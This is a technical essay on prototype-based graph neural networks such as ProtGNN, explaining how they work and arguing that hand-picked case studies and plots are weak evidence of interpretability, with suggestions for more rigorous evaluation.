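# Case studies and t-SNE plots as evidence that prototype-based graph neural networks are interpretable

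## How a prototype-based graph network works and what is claimed for it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and researchers in language processing have used them to classify sentences. Like most neural networks, a GNN does not give a readable reason for its output. Prototype-based GNNs are one attempt to provide one. During training, the network learns a few example patterns, called prototypes, for each class. It then classifies a new graph by measuring the graph's similarity to each prototype. The explanation takes the form "this molecule counts as mutagenic because it resembles these mutagenic fragments", which is roughly how a chemist might argue.

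*ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early and much-cited model of this kind, and offered a few worked examples and a two-dimensional plot as evidence that it is interpretable. Other groups later tested the same model quantitatively, so it is one of the few systems on which the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

### From a molecule to one vector

A molecule is easy to turn into a graph because its atoms can serve as nodes and its chemical bonds as edges. Each node starts with a short vector of facts about its atom. Sentences take more work, and for these Zhang and colleagues use graphs produced by a grammatical parser. Words become nodes, the relations between them become edges, and each word starts with a vector from the language model BERT.

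The network then updates these vectors in rounds, or layers. In each layer every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own and passes the result through a small trainable function. This is message passing. As Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*, explain, after K layers a node's vector summarises what lies within K steps of it. Take a nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, hanging off a carbon ring. After one layer the nitrogen's vector reflects both oxygens and the nearest ring carbon. After two, each oxygen's vector reflects that carbon as well. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the default encoder in ProtGNN, a layer computes

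$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u} \tilde{A}_{uv}\, W^{(k)} h_u^{(k)}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over node v and its neighbours, W holds the trainable weights, Ã scales each contribution by how many connections the two nodes have, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

To classify the whole graph, the network combines the node vectors, one per atom, into a single vector called the graph embedding h. It either adds them up or takes the largest value in each coordinate. In ProtGNN, h has 128 numbers, whatever the size of the molecule.

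Pooling loses a lot of information, since h does not record which atom contributed what. Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) note in *Subgraph Concept Networks* that earlier methods found no meaningful structure in the embeddings after pooling, which they attribute to averaging, because it dilutes the informative nodes. ProtGNN uses sums or maxima, so this criticism may apply less, but it also has only the pooled vector to work with.

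### Scoring a graph against the prototypes

Each class gets a fixed number of prototypes, five in the main experiments. A prototype is a vector of the same length as h, and the network learns it along with its other parameters. If d² is the squared distance between h and a prototype, the similarity score is

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.0001.$$

At d² = 0 this gives log 10,000, about 9.21. At d² = 0.1 it gives 2.40, and at d² = 1 it gives 0.69. The score rises very steeply close to the prototype. Reducing d² from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.7, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds another 6.8. An exact match with one prototype scores higher than three matches at d² = 0.1 combined.

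For each class, the last layer takes a weighted sum of the prototype scores, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Before training, the weight between a prototype and its own class is 1 and every other weight is 0; training can change them. Suppose a network with two classes and five prototypes per class still has its starting weights, and an input lies at d² = 0.1 from one prototype of class A and at d² = 1 from the other nine prototypes. The sum is 2.40 + 4 × 0.69 = 5.17 for class A and 5 × 0.69 = 3.47 for class B, so the softmax gives class A a probability of about 85%. Much of the design's appeal is that anyone can redo this calculation by hand.

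### Training the prototypes

Accuracy alone would not make a prototype representative of anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore add three terms to the usual classification loss. Write f(x_i) for the embedding of training graph x_i, y_i for its class and P_y for the prototypes of class y. The cluster loss is the average squared distance from each graph to the nearest prototype of its own class:

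$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2 .$$

Lowering it pulls every graph towards some prototype of its class. The separation loss has the same form, but with the prototypes of all other classes and a minus sign, so that lowering it pushes graphs away from the wrong prototypes:

$$\mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2 .$$

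The diversity loss compares prototypes within a class. It adds a penalty wherever the cosine of the angle between two of them exceeds a threshold, which the experiments set at 0.3:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \sum_{k}\ \sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ p_i, p_j \in P_k}} \max\big(0,\ \cos(p_i,p_j) - 0.3\big).$$

The three terms have weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 in the total loss. Without the diversity loss, some learned prototypes were nearly identical. Five prototypes per class is a compromise, because accuracy on two datasets rose steeply up to five and then flattened, while a larger set is harder to train and to read. Magister and colleagues describe having to fix this number in advance as a common drawback of prototype-based methods.

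All of these loss terms operate on vectors and class labels and contain no chemistry or grammar, so they don't guarantee that a prototype will correspond to something like a nitro group. If one does, that is a finding about the trained network. The cluster and separation losses do, however, directly favor graph embeddings that cluster around prototypes of their own class.

### From a vector to a picture

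Each ProtGNN prototype is a vector of 128 numbers, which a reader can't recognize as a molecule. In a step called projection, ProtGNN replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest subgraph of a training graph from the same class, and the reader sees that subgraph. Even a small molecule has too many subgraphs to list, so the program looks for a near one with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

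The search starts from a whole training graph. Each move deletes a node at the edge of the graph, preferring nodes with few connections so that the rest stays in one piece, and a path ends when about five nodes remain. The reward is the similarity score between the prototype and the embedding of the remaining piece. For every move a the program records how often it has tried the move, C(a), and the average reward that followed, Q(a). It then picks the move that maximises

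$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)},$$

where R(a) is the immediate reward, b runs over the available moves and λ is 5. The second part is large for moves with few tries, so the search explores at first and later favours moves that led to high similarity. It runs for 20 iterations, and the best piece among all those it visited becomes the new prototype. That piece is the nearest one found, which need not be the nearest one there is.

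ProtGNN copied its design from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a photograph with learned patches, but it projects its prototypes on a different schedule. ProtoPNet projects them as the final step of training, according to *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021), so each prototype ends up equal to the embedding of a real patch. ProtGNN projects its prototypes every 50 epochs (passes through the training data) after the first 100, and ordinary training changes them between projections. The published algorithm lists no projection after the last epoch, so a run that stops early, between two projections, could leave prototypes that no longer match the subgraphs drawn for them.

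Plain ProtGNN compares the embedding of the whole input with each prototype, so it yields a score but does not show where in the molecule the resemblance lies. An extended version, ProtGNN+, adds a subgraph sampler for this purpose. For each edge and each prototype, a small network reads the embeddings of the two end nodes together with the prototype, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the edge belongs to the matching part. The sampler trains to maximise

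$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k, f(G_s)) - \lambda_b \max\Big(0, \sum e_{ij} - B\Big),$$

where G_s is the selected subgraph, e_ij are the edge values, λ_b is 0.01 and the size budget B is 10. ProtGNN+ then computes the similarity scores from these subgraphs, one per prototype. Training on one molecular dataset took 633 seconds, against 506 for ProtGNN, 178 for the plain GCN, and more than two hours when tree search did the sampler's job.

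The sampler searches a molecule for the part that most resembles each prototype, whatever the prototype's class. It returns a best match even when the molecule has little in common with the prototype.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a condition under which pruning leaves a correct prediction unchanged. The subgraph's embedding must stay close to that of the whole graph, and the winning class must lead by at least 2m log((1+δ)(2−δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ lies between 0 and 1. With five prototypes per class, the required lead is always above 6.9, which in a two-class problem means a probability of at least 99.9%. The guarantee therefore covers only very confident predictions, and it does not cover the quality of the explanation.

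### Datasets and accuracy

Six datasets recur in the literature on these models. ProtGNN's own experiments use all but the last.

- MUTAG has 188 molecules with about 18 atoms each, labelled by whether the compound causes mutations.
- BBBP has 2,039 molecules, labelled by whether the compound passes from the blood into the brain.
- Graph-SST2 has 70,042 parsed sentences of about ten words, labelled positive or negative.
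- Graph-Twitter has 6,940 parsed tweets, labelled positive, neutral or negative.
- BA-Shape is a single synthetic graph of 700 nodes, a random network with five-node "house" shapes attached; the task is to say where each node belongs.
- BA-2Motifs has 1,000 synthetic graphs, each a random network with either a house or a five-node ring attached, and that shape alone fixes the label.

The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent over three runs. Each cell lists the results for the original GNN, ProtGNN and ProtGNN+, in that order. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) and the graph attention network (GAT) are two other common encoders.

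| Dataset | GCN | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.3 / 76.7 / 73.3 | 93.3 / 90.7 / 91.7 | 75.0 / 78.3 / 81.7 |
| BBBP | 84.6 / 89.4 / 88.0 | 86.2 / 86.5 / 85.9 | 83.0 / 85.9 / 85.5 |
| Graph-SST2 | 89.7 / 89.9 / 89.0 | 92.2 / 92.0 / 92.3 | 88.1 / 89.1 / 88.7 |
| Graph-Twitter | 67.5 / 68.9 / 66.1 | 66.2 / 75.2 / 76.5 | 69.6 / 64.8 / 66.4 |
| BA-Shape | 91.9 / 95.7 / 94.3 | 92.9 / 95.2 / 95.5 | 92.9 / 93.4 / 93.2 |

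On these datasets the prototype layer reduces accuracy little or not at all, but small differences in accuracy are unreliable. A tenth of MUTAG is about 19 molecules, so one molecule in the test set changes accuracy by about five points, and the standard deviations on that dataset range from 2.9 to 6.4. The result also doesn't hold for every task. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), ProtGNN reached 51% on BA-2Motifs, about what guessing would give, even though the task only requires finding one small shape. The three other self-explaining models in the comparison reached 98% or more.

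Several later models vary this design. PIGNN compares prototypes with the embeddings of single nodes. PGIB learns its prototypes under an information bottleneck, which limits how much of the input the classifier can use. GIP groups nodes into clusters before making any comparisons. Dai and Wang (2022), in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, object that ProtGNN's search is slow and that a fragment of a training graph may not represent its class well. Their model, PxGNN, uses a generator to build new graphs from the prototype vectors.

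### What "meaningful structure" can mean

Papers on these models tend to conclude that the prototypes capture meaningful structure. At least four different claims can hide in that phrase:

1. Recognition: the drawn prototype shows something that people know, such as a nitro group.
2. Use: the network relies on that structure when it classifies.
3. Generality: the structure matters across the class, and not just for the one input on display.
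4. Usefulness: seeing the prototype helps a person predict what the model will do, or correct it.

Recognition and use correspond to the standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They add that faithfulness comes in degrees, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both ideas. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) makes faithfulness measurable for graphs. An explanation subgraph, the part of the input offered as the reason for a prediction, should be sufficient (altering the rest of the graph hardly changes the prediction) and necessary (altering the subgraph does change it).

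An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. A network might identify mutagens by their number of atoms and still show a nitro group as its prototype. A chemist would find that prototype convincing, but it would misrepresent how the model classifies molecules. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who relies on a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

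An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions.

The design seems to produce general explanations, since the same five prototypes serve every member of a class. But Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, point out that the original evaluations of ProtGNN and PGIB looked only at explanations of individual inputs. Those evaluations therefore left open whether a prototype holds for its class.

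### The argument that such models are faithful by construction

Zhang and colleagues would say that there is no need to test whether the network uses its prototypes. Most methods for explaining GNNs are post hoc, meaning that a second procedure examines the trained network and proposes a reason for its decision. That reason may be wrong. ProtGNN compares the input with prototypes as a step in the classification, so they write that its explanation is "always faithful to the classification decisions". This reasoning follows Cynthia Rudin's influential argument for models designed from the start to be interpretable.

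This is partly right. The class scores are weighted sums of similarities to the prototype vectors, so deleting one prototype from the last layer lowers each class's score by exactly that prototype's weight for the class times its similarity. This exactness is a real advantage over post-hoc methods.

The reader never sees those vectors, only subgraphs drawn to represent them, and the guarantee does not extend to the drawings. According to Christiansen and colleagues, the explanations are faithful to the prototypes, but the mapping from prototypes to nodes and edges is inexact because it is not one-to-one. Quite different graphs can have nearly the same embedding. Even when projection makes the prototype equal to the embedding of a fragment with a nitro group and half a ring, one cannot tell from the vector whether the nitro group, the half ring or the size of the fragment brings other molecules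 close to it. That depends on the encoder, which is as opaque as in any other GNN.

Image models provide direct evidence that closeness between embeddings need not match similarity as people see it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets to recognise bird species. In one example, the network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a new photograph. After they added noise too faint for a person to notice, the network matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, and still named the right species. In another experiment, they compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. Similarity scores for those species dropped sharply when they replaced a compressed test photograph with its uncompressed version, so the matches had depended partly on compression marks that people would not notice in a picture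 of a prototype. Errors like the first are easy to spot in birds because anyone can tell a stomach from a head. *This looks like what?* (2025), which reviews the problems of such image models, still describes the gap between computed and human similarity as unresolved.

Earlier designs that looked interpretable have disappointed. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model focuses on each word. Many researchers read these weights as explanations until a series of studies cast doubt on them. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) study self-explaining GNNs that extract a subgraph and then classify from it. They prove that several of these models can have perfect accuracy even when the subgraph is unrelated to how the model infers the label.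 The theorem does not cover ProtGNN, but these cases support Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that a claim of inherent interpretability should be verified like any other.

Verifying an explanation under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) means checking, among other things, that its variables take part in the computation and that it predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. ProtGNN's similarity scores meet both requirements if the intervention is to delete a prototype. But deleting the highlighted nitro group from the molecule changes the messages that the neighbouring atoms receive, and with them the embedding of the whole molecule, so all ten similarities in a two-class network can shift at once. Neither the drawing nor the weights beside it show the size or direction of these shifts. A chemist looking at the picture would expect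 the score for the matching prototype to fall and the others to stay about the same.

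## Chosen examples from molecules and text

In papers on these models, a case study is a figure that shows one input (a molecule or a sentence), some of the prototypes, the parts of the input that resemble them, and the resulting prediction. Zhang and colleagues present four case studies of ProtGNN, two in the main text (MUTAG and Graph-SST2) and two in the appendix (BBBP and Graph-Twitter). These figures and one t-SNE plot are the only evidence they offer that ProtGNN's prototypes capture something meaningful.

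### The four ProtGNN examples

All four examples come from ProtGNN+, because plain ProtGNN doesn't highlight part of the input. For each class, the figure shows several prototypes with the largest weights in the last layer. Each prototype appears beside the part of the input that the sampler picked as most similar to it.

In the MUTAG example, the task is to decide whether a molecule is mutagenic. Citing Debnath and colleagues, who published the data in 1991, Zhang and colleagues take carbon rings and nitro groups (NO₂) as signs of mutagenicity. They then observe that the prototypes of the mutagenic class capture both structures well. In the first row for that class, the sampler highlights a nitro group and part of a carbon ring in the input, which look much like the prototype next to them.

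The Graph-SST2 example is a line from a review that recommends a film for grandchildren and grandparents because nobody will be bored. The label is positive, and the highlighted words are "never worry about bored". One positive prototype reads "kind of entertainment love to have", and one negative prototype reads "embarrassed by invention". The input scores much higher against the positive prototypes. Zhang and colleagues add that text examples may be easier to judge than molecules because a reader needs no special training.

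The appendix gives less detail about its two examples. For Graph-Twitter, the input is a positive tweet, the highlighted words are "amazing lady gaga I love", and the figure shows prototypes for all three classes. For BBBP, the appendix shows one molecule, but the text names no substructure, so a reader who is not a chemist can't tell whether the example succeeds. BA-Shape has no case study, although it is the only one of the five datasets whose correct motif is known by construction.

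Zhang and colleagues conclude from these examples that the method provides interpretable evidence for its classifications. They do not say how they chose the four inputs. Both text inputs are positive, and they discuss no input that the network misclassified, although ProtGNN+ with the default GCN encoder misclassified about five of the 19 MUTAG molecules in a typical test set. A worked example of one of these errors would have been informative, because if the highlighted parts resemble the prototypes just as convincingly when the classification is wrong, the resemblance does not indicate whether a classification is right.

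### Other groups drew the same model and saw something else

In two later papers, researchers trained ProtGNN on mutagenicity data and drew its prototypes again beside the results of their own new model. Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, show the prototypes that ProtGNN matched to one mutagenic molecule. These contain many rings but leave out the nitro group. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the pooled embedding, where the many ring atoms outweigh the few atoms of the nitro group. In the same figure, their own model, PGIB, identifies the nitro group. Liu and colleagues (2025) show the highest-weighted prototype for each MUTAG class. They report that ProtGNN misses the nitro group, PGIB assigns it to the wrong class, and their new model, GraphOracle, assigns it to the correct one.

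| Figure in | What it draws | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Several top-weighted prototypes per class | Nitro group and rings | – | – |
| Seo and colleagues | Prototypes matched to one mutagenic molecule | Rings, no nitro group | Nitro group | – |
| Liu and colleagues | One top-weighted prototype or subgraph per class | No nitro group | Nitro group, in the non-mutagenic class | Nitro group |

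Each model looks good in the paper that introduced it and bad in the next one. This can happen without bad faith, because people spend more time tuning and inspecting their own model than a competitor's. But someone who read only one of these papers would come away with a confident and possibly wrong impression.

The simplest difference between the figures is the number of prototypes they show. Suppose two of the five mutagenic prototypes contain a nitro group, and a prototype's weight is unrelated to whether it contains one. For the same trained network, a figure with three prototypes would then include at least one nitro group 90% of the time, and a figure with one prototype would do so 40% of the time. On BA-2Motifs, for example, Liu and colleagues drew the top four prototypes per class, and ProtGNN's second prototype for the "house" class contains the house, along with some surplus nodes.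 The house would have been missing if they had drawn only the top prototype, as they did for MUTAG.

The prototype with the highest weight is also not necessarily the one that matters most, because similarity counts as well as weight. A prototype with weight 1.1 at a squared distance of 1 from most molecules adds about 0.76, whereas one with weight 1.0 at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 2.40. Since these weights all start equal, a tiny difference may decide which prototype has the highest weight if training changes them only a little.

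The encoder may differ too. Zhang and colleagues used GCN by default, and Seo and colleagues used GIN for every model. Liu and colleagues say they kept the original settings apart from the projection schedule, but their accuracy figures suggest they used GIN. On BA-2Motifs, their plain GCN reached 52.2%, their plain GIN 99.8%, and their ProtGNN 99.6%, far above the near-chance result in Christiansen and colleagues' comparison. A different encoder places different molecules close together, so there is no reason to expect the same prototypes.

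Chance also plays a large part on a dataset this small. ProtGNN stops training based on its accuracy on a validation set, which for MUTAG has only 18 molecules. In Liu and colleagues' runs, ProtGNN averaged 98.9% on the validation molecules, which corresponds to one error across five runs, and 78.0% on the test molecules. With so few validation molecules, it is hard to distinguish a good stopping point from a lucky one, and the figure shows the prototypes the network had when training stopped.

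Projection adds further variation. Liu and colleagues started it at epoch 50 instead of 100 so that it would happen at least once on every dataset. This suggests that some runs under the original schedule would have stopped before the first projection.

The search that finds the drawable subgraph may favour rings, because it tends to delete the atoms with the fewest connections. In MUTAG graphs, which leave out hydrogen, each oxygen of a nitro group has one connection and every ring atom has at least two, so the oxygens are among the first candidates for deletion. High similarity can still lead the search to pieces that keep them, but a short search may not find such a piece. All three research groups used this kind of search for ProtGNN, so it can't explain why they disagree. But it could produce drawings of rings even for a network that responds strongly to nitro groups.

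The papers disagree about what a good prototype looks like. Zhang and colleagues cite Debnath for the view that carbon rings tend to be mutagenic. Seo and colleagues cite the same paper, along with an earlier machine-learning paper, for the view that carbon rings have nothing to do with mutagenicity, so a prototype that shows only a ring counts as a success under the first view but a failure under the second.

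A picture that looks wrong is hard to interpret. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, repeat a warning from earlier work that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from an error in the model or in the procedure that produces the explanation, and that inspection cannot show which. In BA-2Motifs, only the difference between a house and a ring determines the label, so a network that is right 99.6% of the time must respond to that difference in some way. Yet Liu and colleagues found no ring among ProtGNN's top four prototypes for the ring class. The figure is consistent with a network that recognises houses and treats everything else as a ring, but also with one that recognises rings that the search drew badly.

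### Words that already contain their neighbours

The text examples look more convincing than the molecules because anyone can see that "never worry about bored" is a favourable comment on a film, but they have a weakness that the molecules lack.

Each atom in MUTAG starts with a vector that records only its element. When the sampler cuts a nitro group and half a ring out of a molecule and the encoder processes that piece, the resulting vectors contain almost no information about the remaining atoms, though a little may leak through edges that the sampler has only partly switched off. In the molecular examples, a high similarity score therefore mainly reflects the highlighted piece, not the rest of the molecule.

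The word vectors in Graph-SST2 come from BERT, which reads a whole sentence and adjusts each word's vector to the words around it, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on the model, every word vector contains at least some information about its context. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) measured how much by training small classifiers to predict properties of the surrounding words from a single word's vector, for BERT and two other language models. The classifiers could predict all the properties tested, often almost perfectly, though the models differed in which words carried which information.

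In the film review example, BERT reads the full sentence and produces a vector for each word, and the parser links the words into a graph. The sampler cuts out "never worry about bored" only after these steps. By then, the vector for "bored" may already encode that the boredom is negated, that the sentence is a recommendation, and that it mentions grandparents. The encoder receives four nodes, but they can carry the sentiment of all 14 words. If they do, four other words might have scored just as high, and the highlighted words may not be the ones that contain the evidence for the prediction.

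The prototype has the same problem. "Kind of entertainment love to have" is a fragment of a training sentence, and the network computed its vectors in the context of the whole sentence. The network may therefore be comparing two whole sentences when the reader sees only two short phrases.

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the survey that introduced Graph-SST2 and Graph-Twitter, addresses a related danger. It explains that BERT was not trained further on the sentiment labels, because the word vectors might then encode the label itself and make the graph structure irrelevant. This sensible precaution does not stop each word's vector from including ordinary context from other words.

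This is a problem for ProtGNN if its word vectors come from BERT's output, as is usual, but not if they come from BERT's input table, where each word has one fixed vector. It would be easy to check which was used. One could also run BERT on the highlighted words alone and recompute the similarity. A large drop would mean that the original score depended on words outside the highlight, although part of the drop might occur because "never worry about bored" is not a normal English phrase. Fixed word vectors avoid that complication but require retraining the network, probably with some loss of accuracy.

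Graph-SST2 is also limited as a test of explanations because nobody has marked which words a correct explanation should pick out. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which presents a method for explaining networks after training, gives this as its reason for relying on visual inspection. It chooses its examples from the longer sentences, because some sentences have only a few words, and shows two that are negative and correctly classified. This partial selection rule is more than Zhang and colleagues disclose, but thousands of sentences would satisfy it.

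### How much a few good examples can support

Suppose someone draws n inputs at random, looks at the explanation for each, and finds that all n look right. If the true share of inputs with good-looking explanations is p, the chance of this happening is pⁿ. Values of p for which that chance falls below 5% are hard to believe, so the lowest credible value is the one that solves pⁿ = 0.05:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

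If every example in a random sample is flawless, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate of flawless examples is 0.05 for one example, 0.47 for four, 0.74 for ten and 0.86 for 20. Reaching 0.95 takes 59 flawless examples.

ProtGNN's four case studies come from four separately trained networks, one per dataset, so each network has only one example. Even if that example were a success drawn at random, it would show with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of the network's explanations look right. Pooling the four examples raises this lower bound to 47%, but this assumes that the success rate is the same for molecules, film reviews and tweets. It also counts the BBBP picture as a success, which the paper's text does not claim.

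These bounds apply to random draws. If a person chooses the examples after looking at them, there is no bound at all. Suppose only 30% of explanations look right. Someone who inspects ten will find at least two good ones with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} - 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{9} \approx 0.85,$$

and two are enough for a figure. With larger test sets, selection can hide almost any failure rate. At a success rate of 10%, looking through all 19 MUTAG test molecules turns up at least one good example 86% of the time. The Graph-SST2 test set has about 7,000 sentences, so even if only one explanation in a thousand looked right, there would be about seven to choose from.

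Nothing suggests that Zhang and colleagues searched in this way, and they may have taken the first molecule in the file. But a reader can't tell, because the figure would look the same in either case. The four examples show only that the success rate is above zero.

Researchers can also choose what counts as a success. If a nitro group, a carbon ring, and part of a ring with a nitro group all count, a prototype from MUTAG has many ways to succeed. The title of Debnath's paper describes the compounds as aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so both structures are common regardless of label. If, for illustration, 80% of randomly cut pieces of these molecules contained one or the other, three random pieces would all look like successes about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), without any learning.

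Even a perfect record on a large random sample would support only the claim of recognition, and not the claim of use.

### Patterns in random directions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how easily people find meaning in examples of this kind by studying single neurons in BERT's last layer. A common way to work out what a neuron responds to is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, which makes it look like a neuron for song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels were about people pulling objects out of coats and briefcases.

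To see whether this was typical, the team assembled three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top sentences for 25 randomly selected neurons, the top sentences for 33 random directions in BERT's embedding space, and 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set without knowing its kind. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. A neuron showed about 2.5 different patterns on average across the four text collections.

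The most troubling result is that random directions, which correspond to nothing that BERT learned as a unit, looked as meaningful as the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to local coherence, meaning that BERT places similar sentences near each other. Sentences that lie far out in any one direction therefore tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble each other. They also found that each text collection occupies its own region of the space, which explains why the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

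A prototype network's encoder, like any trained encoder, puts similar molecules near each other. If one replaced a learned prototype with an arbitrary point among the embeddings of mutagenic molecules, the usual search would still return a piece of a mutagenic molecule, and the best-matching parts of other molecules would probably resemble it. ProtGNN's case studies include no comparison that would show whether learned prototypes look more meaningful than arbitrary points, so that question remains open.

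The experiment also shows that selecting examples by a fixed rule is not enough to make them trustworthy. Taking the ten sentences with the highest activation prevents cherry-picking, but it still led to a confident and wrong interpretation of neuron 221. Testing on a second collection of text exposed the error. A ProtGNN trained on MUTAG could be checked in the same way, by running it on a larger collection, such as the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, and seeing whether the best matches for each prototype still share the structure in its drawing.

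### How common example-only evidence is

Evaluating explanations only with examples, as ProtGNN did, was not unusual at the time. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining machine-learning models, all from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third evaluated their explanations only with examples, a share that fell over the period, and 58% used some quantitative measure. These counts exclude measures of the predictive model itself, such as accuracy and running time, so ProtGNN's accuracy table would not count as an evaluation of its explanations.

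Some papers without quantitative tests argued that their models were interpretable by design and so needed no evaluation, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' position. Of the papers with quantitative tests, 73 measured only one property, often how well the explanations agreed with what people already believe. A paper can therefore include quantitative tests without testing whether the model uses what the explanation shows.

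The survey ends in 2020 and covers explanation methods in general. The change has been slower for prototype GNNs. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) write in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* that researchers still assess these models, and the related graph kernel networks, mostly by looking at the learned patterns, without systematic evaluation. They propose a set of metrics for evaluating the models systematically.

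### What examples are good for

Looking at examples is still useful. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that research on the insides of neural networks is a young field, in which observation has to come before measurement. Biologists discovered cells by looking through microscopes, and counting white blood cells became a useful test only much later. A single number can often decide between a few well-understood hypotheses in a mature field, but it gives little help to researchers in a young field who don't yet know which hypotheses to consider.

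Numbers can also mislead. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric and measure it with great care, although nobody has shown that it tracks the property it is claimed to represent. In their own group's work on extracting features from language models, one change to the training method looked promising in the summary statistics. The researchers discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features themselves.

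They count a single observation as evidence if it shows what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or to have come from the measuring instrument or any other source. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass this test even if he looked at hundreds of dull specimens first, because no lens produces such a pattern by accident, so cherry-picking does no harm in that case. This is the best argument available for relying on a few striking examples, and it is worth testing against ProtGNN's figures.

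I think it fails there, for a reason that Olah and Jermyn give themselves.

In some saliency maps, which colour the parts of a photograph that matter to an image classifier, most of the visible structure comes from the photograph. Similarly, a ProtGNN prototype is always a piece of a real training molecule, so its rings and nitro groups would look just as orderly if the network had learned nothing. The network contributes only the choice of piece, and one choice gives little information about what it has learned.

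Despite this objection, a single example can still prove that something is possible. If Zhang and colleagues' figure is accurate, training a ProtGNN can produce a prototype with a nitro group in it. Likewise, Liu and colleagues' figure is enough to refute the idea that ProtGNN's top prototype always shows the nitro group, but it does not show how often the group is missing.

A selected failure is more informative than a selected success when testing a general claim. Hoffmann and colleagues also selected the photograph in which their bird classifier matched a head to a stomach, but that one example disproves the assumption that a high similarity score guarantees a visible resemblance.

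Examples also suggest hypotheses, and Seo and colleagues' picture of ring-filled prototypes was a reasonable place to start. It accompanies their diagnosis that the pooled embedding is at fault. Based on that diagnosis, they design a network that selects a subgraph before comparing anything with a prototype. They write that visual evaluation alone may be unreliable because it is subjective, and they add scores for how predictions change when only the selected part, or only the rest, remains.

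### Making a case study more informative

Most of the weaknesses above are easy to fix. The simplest fix is to show every prototype or test molecule when there are only a few. A two-class ProtGNN has only ten prototypes, and ten small molecules fit on one page. Showing all ten with their weights would make it clear that none were left out, and would have made the disagreement over the nitro group much easier to resolve. An appendix could hold the whole MUTAG test set of 19 molecules.

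Larger test sets require a random sample, drawn with a published seed. The sample should include inputs that the network misclassified and explanations that look wrong. A larger sample with some failures can support a stronger claim than a small one with none. If 17 of 20 randomly drawn explanations look right, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 66%, whereas four random examples with no failures give a bound of only 47%.

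Researchers have to decide what counts as success before they look at the pictures. For MUTAG, this means writing down whether a ring alone counts, whether a partial nitro group counts, and what a prototype of the non-mutagenic class should show. Otherwise, a generous reader can accept almost any fragment of an aromatic molecule as a success.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' study is a good model for the rest. They selected neurons at random, mixed in sets that should have had no meaning, and did not tell the annotators which was which. A similar test for prototypes would mix the learned ones with random pieces of training molecules from the same class and ask chemists to mark those that show a recognised cause of mutagenicity. If the chemists marked 80% of the learned prototypes and 20% of the random pieces, there would be a strong case that they recognise what the prototypes show, but if they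 marked 75% of the random pieces, the prototypes would have added almost nothing.

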